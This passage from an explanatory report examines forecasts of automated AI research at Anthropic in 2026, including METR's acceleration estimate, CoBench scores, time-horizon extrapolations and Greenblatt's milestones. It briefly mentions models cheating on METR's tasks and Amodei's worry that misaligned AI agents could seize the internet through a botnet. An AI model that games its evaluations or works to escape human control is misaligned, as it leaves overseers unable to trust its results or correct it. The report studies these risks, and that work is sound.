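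Claude Opus 4.7, the next public model, did not continue the jump. Anthropic placed it about 1 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of progress at the rate of 13.6 points a year that Anthropic then used. Opus 4.7 did not affect the ratio because Anthropic fits its lines only to models that set a new high score. This is reasonable for tracking the best model available, but it means a weaker release cannot lower the slope.

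More computing power or one good idea from a human researcher could also make the slope steeper, so Anthropic has to judge separately how much AI contributed.

### The August report

Anthropic's next assessment, *Risk Report: August 2026*, covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It raised its rating for a separate risk, that models act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

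The company reported early signs of acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, and AI assistance was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* adds that the capability data in the report curved upwards but fell short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary that Anthropic also believed AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. If so, the jump did little to meet the acceleration test's condition on automation.

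Mowshowitz found the index hard to reconcile with his impression of how fast AI was moving. One possible explanation is that AI was helping but research was also getting harder, so the two effects partly cancelled out, though he thought this was a stretch.

The August report also introduced CoBench, a test of whether models could replace researchers. The test uses technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often a model can find the root cause. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It regards a score of about 85% as the level at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

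| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mowshowitz considers its score remarkably high for a test of this kind. But Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, so a difference of a few points between models may mean little. Anthropic also set the 85% mark by judgment, and the test only measures whether a model can find the cause of a problem that somebody has already noticed and decided is worth solving. A model could reach 85% and still be unable to choose a good research direction, which the staff surveys suggest is one of the harder skills to automate.

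CoBench and the capability index also give different results for Model 2. It scores 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't try to improve its general skills. If he is right, the index could understate how useful such models are for research, and Anthropic might miss early signs of acceleration by relying on it.

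Keeping Model 2 inside the company also removed the kind of evidence that had persuaded METR in May, because outsiders could not test the model themselves or see what months of public use revealed.

### New estimates in September and October

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development at each level of automation. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that 26%.

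This is a large change in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overestimates Claude's part in a project would inflate the figure, and if newer models shared that bias, comparing the models would not reveal it. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly the field advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects while the few that matter most still wait for a senior researcher or computing power.

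Anthropic's estimates of overall progress were also rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in late September, and about 1.7 times from a later card for Haiku, its line of smaller models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Both figures are below a doubling, though "at least 1.5" doesn't rule one out.

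### METR's findings in November

On 5 November METR published a much deeper, 11-week investigation. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. As of October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

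The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. He says someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

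If progress sped up after October 2025, it had been faster for about four months when Anthropic described it as steady in its February report. That description may still have been reasonable, since few models had appeared by then and Anthropic had stressed its low confidence. But it suggests that confirming a change in pace with the index can take most of a year.

Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, so METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey apply to them too. Even if they are accurate, overall progress had only about doubled.

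Some observers had expected less and were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the investigators found acceleration only because they expected to.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret it. Perhaps METR's most consequential finding is that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis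 behind it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis "in the coming weeks" that would include where the company stood relative to the threshold.

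METR reviewed the August report at the same time, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is only an early warning.

### What the results imply for early 2027

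Anthropic's early-2027 projection now looks likely to come true through acceleration, at least in AI research. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Companies tend to list risks generously in such filings, so the statement would be modest evidence alone, but it is stronger evidence when combined with METR's estimate.

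Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra bases this view on METR's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so an estimate of 1.9 and rising could meet the threshold.

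The case is strong but not conclusive. METR's confidence interval extends well below 2. Its baseline may also differ from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the average over an earlier period, whereas since July the policy has also used the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's models improved faster than that average during some sustained part of the period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. METR found no bottlenecks, which supports the policy's other condition, that further acceleration be likely, but the public cannot examine the evidence.

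Full automation by early 2027 has much less support. METR found that people remained in control of research at Anthropic and used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Model 2's CoBench score was more than 22 points below the level that Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff, though two newer models had followed by October, so that gap may have narrowed.

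Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That would also bring full automation sooner. But the extrapolation extends a trend that METR measured over about one year, and it assumes that each gain in AI capability will keep making the next one come faster.

Outside confirmation may also come late. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models almost four months after the date that view covered. On a similar schedule, METR would publish its judgment of a model that Anthropic finishes in February 2027 in June of that year.

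## Forecasts drawn from the growing length of tasks

Anthropic's reasons for its early-2027 date remain private, but outsiders can check forecasts of automated research that extrapolate the growth of METR's time horizon. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone can repeat the calculation and see how the date changes with the assumptions.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of time horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, although the major AI companies give it free computing credits.

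### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It asks them to finish as quickly as possible and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took during quality checks.

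METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the original tasks range in length from 1 second to 16 hours. All are self-contained, and a computer can score them. A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

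METR then has the model attempt each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and METR rescores them where necessary. METR fits its logistic curve to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty.

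The 50% horizon averages over uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version of the measure. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the models' horizons against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The table shows rounded values for some leading models, most of them from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

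| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR's revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added longer tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available.

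### From a growth rate to a date

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* used a rate between these two, with the length of tasks AI can complete doubling roughly every four months. If the trend held, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within AI's reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027.

The calculation behind such a forecast is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t the time since then and D the doubling time. From 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 12 × 2^(12/4), or 96 hours, a year later. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two rates and adds the dates at which the horizon would reach longer projects, counting 160 working hours to a month.

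| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Reaches one month's work | Reaches six months' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| 4 months | 96 hours | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 89 days | About 200 hours | January 2027 | August 2027 |

Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is fairly safe on this arithmetic. If "weeks" means two working weeks, task length would reach that in September 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. The forecast for 2026 was safer still, because METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is two working days.

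The doubling time matters much more for long projects. The forecast dates for one month's work are 15 months apart, and those for six months' work are 26 months apart. There is no formula for deciding which length would amount to automating a research team. But large teams often work on projects that last months, and AI would be able to do even one month's work by early 2027 only at the 89-day rate.

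The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. Anthropic illustrates the growth with three of its own models, whose horizons rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours a year after that, doubling about every three months. But GPT-4 had already reached 4 minutes in March 2023. Starting from GPT-4 spreads the same growth over three years instead of two and gives a doubling time of nearly five months.

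Early growth may also have been easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder. A trend that begins with a 4-minute model includes most of that easier range. Anthropic's last two models are above the range, however, and the growth from 90 minutes to 12 hours still gives a doubling time of four months.

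Forecasters who assumed slower growth underestimated progress in 2026. Redwood Research extended the trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of the year, but METR reported that level in May. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A month later, she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but the horizon had more than doubled in the two and a half months since Opus 4.5.

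Growth could still slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers can't keep multiplying that spending quickly once it takes up much of their budget. Anthropic also considers that its trends may be S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten, but it thinks a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has slowed yet.

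The absence of a slowdown so far is weak evidence for a 2028 forecast that needs six or seven more doublings, though it supports a forecast for the next few months much better. METR points out that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

### Jack Clark's probabilities and the mid-2028 extrapolation

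Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and heads its research institute on the effects of AI, made a bolder forecast in May 2026. He gave about a 30% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that a person could ask to make a better version of itself, which it would do "completely autonomously".

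Clark told Axios that the technological trend he saw would, if anything, speed up. He acknowledged that people have always had to supply the new ideas, and his forecast assumes that AI will learn to generate them. *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with Marina Favaro, argues that breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The paper says Claude is already good at that kind of work. It adds that AI may eventually acquire judgment about what to study, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

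These numbers imply that if no such system exists at the end of 2027, Clark would give it about a 43% chance of appearing during 2028 (30 divided by 70). They also put a rough limit on the probability he could give to one part of Anthropic's early-2027 projection, the full automation of AI research. That probability cannot be higher than his 30% for the end of 2027, and is presumably well below it.

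Forecasting from task length that an AI will build its own successor requires judgment, because METR has never measured a task that large. The June essay is also more cautious than Clark's own forecast. It describes the most likely near-term future as one in which AI does much of the development while people still set the direction and judge the results, and it gives no date for full autonomy. Both views could be right if people keep that role for only a year or two.

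In September 2026 more than 20 scientists from AI laboratories and universities published a paper with a forecast that extends about as far ahead as Clark's. They wrote that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 12 hours to about 1,500 by June 2028, or more than nine months' work, which fits the forecast comfortably. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only 192 hours, a little over one month's work. But a system that fails half the time has not automated a project in the ordinary sense, so the forecast depends on either fast growth or much better reliability.

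### How well METR can measure the newest models

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, but it has few that the best models fail. The original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised suite has 31 long tasks, but METR has timed people on only five of them.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 40 hours in February 2027 starting from 5 hours, or 528 hours starting from 66. This range is wider than the difference between forecasts that use a seven-month and an 89-day doubling time. Fitting a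 line through many models reduces the error, but any claim that growth has recently sped up depends heavily on the newest models.

In May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, its measurements for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. At the four-month doubling rate, growing from 11 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half, so the choice of scoring rule could shift a forecast by that much.

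The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting those failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

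The same analysis supports the method, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks alike moves the line up or down without changing its slope. At the four-month rate, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks are longer than METR's figures suggest, and growth has been faster than it appears.

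METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

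An indirect estimate points to slower growth than Anthropic's four-month rate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam's November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If these are 50% horizons, they fall between the 29 hours projected for November at the seven-month rate and the 57 hours projected at the four-month rate. Todd's method depends on the index and the time horizon still rising together at task lengths that METR could not measure well.

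### Succeeding half the time

Anthropic's essay says AI can "reliably complete" tasks of the lengths it gives, but a footnote explains that those lengths are for a 50% success rate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, calls this a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and that a measure requiring only 50% success does not address it. He also notes that AI has plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% success, and more at 95%.

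METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar, and it expects a similar trend at higher rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If the trends for 50% and 80% success do run in parallel, requiring 80% only delays the forecasts. Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon for 80% success at 4 hours, a quarter of its 16-hour horizon for 50% success. A factor of four is two doublings, so the stricter standard adds eight months if horizons double every four months, and 14 months if they double every seven. At the faster rate, month-long tasks would come within reach in early 2028 rather than May 2027.

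The difference matters more when failures are harder to spot. If a test shows within minutes that a program doesn't work, a company can run the model again. But it might take months to discover that a research project went wrong in its second week.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that results on these tasks are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The tasks don't involve working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

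METR concedes much of this. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The people it times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or contractor could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project might need far less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences are another reason to doubt that AI research is a good proxy for robotics or energy.

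Naam makes a similar criticism using data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his comparison, extrapolations on METR's scale are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. METR's staff had expected a gap of perhaps up to ten times.

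Even a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether performance on real work improves as fast as performance on METR's tasks. Naam says that it doesn't and that the gap is widening.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, support both sides. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to the rate on METR's tasks.

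But on the same curves, the 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. These numbers are rough, because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved. If they are roughly right, METR's reply to Marcus does not apply to OpenAI's research, where the agents have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

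Anthropic reports faster progress on its own work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic also tested research judgment by finding 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showing models the work up to that point and asking what they would do next. A Claude judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

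METR's November evaluations also test judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' work, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America.

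Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. The improvement within a year suggests that judgment is not a permanent limit on models, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

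## Anthropic's 2025 expectation of powerful AI

In March 2025, almost a year before it published its safety roadmap, Anthropic was already forecasting powerful AI for about early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's sceptical essay of November 2025, worked out what would have to happen during 2026 for the forecast to be right. By his milestones, AI has mostly progressed more slowly this year than Anthropic's forecast required, but faster than Greenblatt predicted.

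### How strongly Anthropic stated the forecast

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) formally responded to the White House science office's request for ideas on a national AI plan, saying that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic used its strongest wording in a blog post about this response, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

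Anthropic attributed that expectation to Amodei's essay. Redwood Research finds this strange, because the essay contains only the weaker claim.

The deadlines differ too. The submission's "late 2026 or 2027" runs to the end of 2027, whereas the blog post's forecast could fail in the middle of that year. The submission also makes an unhedged prediction: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." That gives Anthropic until January 2029. Greenblatt reads the sentence as expressing a probability of perhaps 80%.

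Anthropic described much the same system each time. Besides matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, it would use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It would reason through tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Amodei adds in his essay that a developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He and Anthropic call this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

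Anthropic gave little evidence for the date. In the blog post, it cited two products it had just released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, and similar progress at other companies. It used the forecast to argue for tighter chip export controls, government testing of AI models and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, all of which would be more urgent if powerful AI arrived early.

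It isn't clear how many people at Anthropic shared the expectation. Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held a similar view. Greenblatt knew of nobody there besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

### What Amodei and Anthropic say now

The blog post was still online with the same wording on 28 November 2026. Amodei's more recent essays are mainly about the speed of AI progress and its dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) says humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that he argued world-transforming AI could be two years away, or about January 2028. He described this as a possibility, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 expectation.

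By September he was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He called for developers to slow down and thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He therefore still expected AI to become far more dangerous at about the time Anthropic had named.

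In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". He proposes laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

These proposals make the 2025 forecast harder to judge. If developers slow down before mid-2027 and powerful AI doesn't arrive, Anthropic could say that the technology was on schedule and that people chose to delay it. To support that claim, it would have to show how close its models had come.

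In May 2026, Clark forecast about a 30% chance of AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2027, which is better evidence that the expectation has weakened. Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI is at least as demanding and his deadline is six months earlier, so Clark's probability for it should be lower. A probability that low is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's words "we expect". Anthropic could object that Greenblatt's definition is too strict, but it doesn't appear to have answered him publicly, although he invited corrections.

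### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt's test covers three abilities: running AI research, doing the remote part of scientific work and doing most remote white-collar jobs. The forecast fails if AI plainly has none of them at the start of July 2027.

For AI research, the system could still on rare occasions ask a person how to settle a conflict between priorities. Developers would supply the computing power and data, so the system wouldn't have to build data centres or collect measurements from the physical world.

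The claim about science applies to any one company or laboratory at a time, once the system has the background information it needs. There might not be enough computing power to automate all of them at once. For office work, Greenblatt guesses that there would be enough computing power for more than a quarter of the work that people in the United States can do remotely.

Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as ending in April, so the July date gives Anthropic two extra months. AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The others could take longer to judge because a system might need time to learn a particular job. A company could also keep its best system secret, but Greenblatt expects that strong public evidence would soon follow.

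### The milestones for 2026

Greenblatt wanted to find out before 2027 who was right, so he assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress, placed the completion of powerful AI in March 2027 and worked backwards from that date.

He took the order of events from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that other forecasters published in 2025. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real progress was about four months behind the scenario, and Anthropic's date was six months earlier than the scenario's. To meet Anthropic's date, progress that took 27 months in the scenario therefore had to fit into 17, or about 60% of the time.

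| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | About half of tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not stated | All or nearly all research engineering |
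| February 2027 | Not stated | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

"Five times" means that AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers did all their engineering work, including planning and meetings, five times as fast. It doesn't mean five times the output, which also depends on computing power. The task lengths are the time a capable engineer with no special knowledge of the project would need.

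This is a middle path for someone who gives powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of at least 50%. Greenblatt thought such a person should also give powerful AI before October 2026 a probability of more than 25%.

On this path, the length of tasks that AI usually completes grows from one working day in March to ten in June, doubling about every 27 days. Greenblatt's forecast for December 2026 was close to the path's description of March. He expected AI to make engineers 1.75 times as fast and to complete typical tasks that take nearly a day. The task length was 1.5 hours in October 2025, so his forecast implies a doubling time of about six months.

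### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

His main reason was that existing trends were too slow. He then considered what might make progress much faster than the trends suggested.

Greenblatt expected AI to speed up its own development well before it automated engineering, but thought a large speedup would require more capable systems than were likely in 2026. Time horizons might also grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can notice and correct its mistakes has less trouble with each further doubling of task length. For AI to automate engineering by December, this effect would have had to appear almost fully within the next two doublings. Greenblatt thought such a curve could be made roughly consistent with past data only by overfitting. A simpler trend fitted better, so he considered the effect unlikely to appear that soon.

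He also thought that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a breakthrough in methods large enough to break the existing trend. That trend already included substantial advances, and he thought breakthroughs of that size happened about once a decade.

Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the argument that AI had gone from barely able to work on software independently to fairly good at it in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a similar change, in which models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies within four years. Greenblatt conceded that METR's trend was short and that people might have noticed it only because it happened to look neat. Partly for this reason, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times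 as fast by the end of 2026.

Even if AI automated engineering by then, Greenblatt thought powerful AI in early 2027 would be less likely than not. METR compares models with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and AI has often needed more than a year to get from one level to the other. Full automation would probably also require many unusual skills that matter little in most tasks. He thought getting from automated engineering to powerful AI could take another one to four years, although he accepted that it might take much less.

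### How 2026 compares with both forecasts

In the spring, engineers' speed was close to Anthropic's path, which required AI to make them 1.8 times as fast in March. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by the start of April, AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times in January. He thought the gain was larger at Anthropic. Later in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that Anthropic's research engineers were about 1.75 times as fast. He had forecast that speedup for December, so by his own estimate it came eight months early.

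Anthropic reported a much higher figure, saying that Mythos Preview made its technical staff about four times as productive. If that meant the same thing as Greenblatt's measure, Anthropic had already passed the milestone for June. Greenblatt doubted it, and thought well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5.

Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by productivity. An engineer might say that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but still be willing to give up AI in exchange for working just 1.6 times as fast. Some of the week's work may have been low-value tasks that the engineer took on only because AI made them easy. Similarly, Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in its lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

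The evidence from the autumn is more favourable to Anthropic's path. Staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, though Greenblatt distrusts answers of this kind. But METR also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before. Under Greenblatt's rough model, AI would have to make staff almost five times as fast to produce that increase on its own. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so the implied figure is somewhat lower, but not far from the factor of five that the path gives for September.

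Task length fell well short of Anthropic's path, which required about 80 hours in June. METR reported 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview in May, which becomes at least 8 hours inside a company under Greenblatt's halving rule. Greenblatt had not expected AI to reach day-long tasks until December, and a steady trend towards that forecast would have given about 4 hours in June. The 8-hour figure is one doubling ahead of his forecast and more than three doublings behind Anthropic's path.

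The true figures could be higher or lower. METR's 16 hours is a lower bound, but Greenblatt now thinks that tasks inside AI companies may be up to three times harder than METR's, rather than twice. Dividing 16 by three gives about 5 hours, which agrees with his estimate for Anthropic at the start of April. That estimate used the time needed by an engineer who already knew the code. A newcomer would need more time, so a 5-hour task by that measure might count as a longer one by the standard of his milestones.

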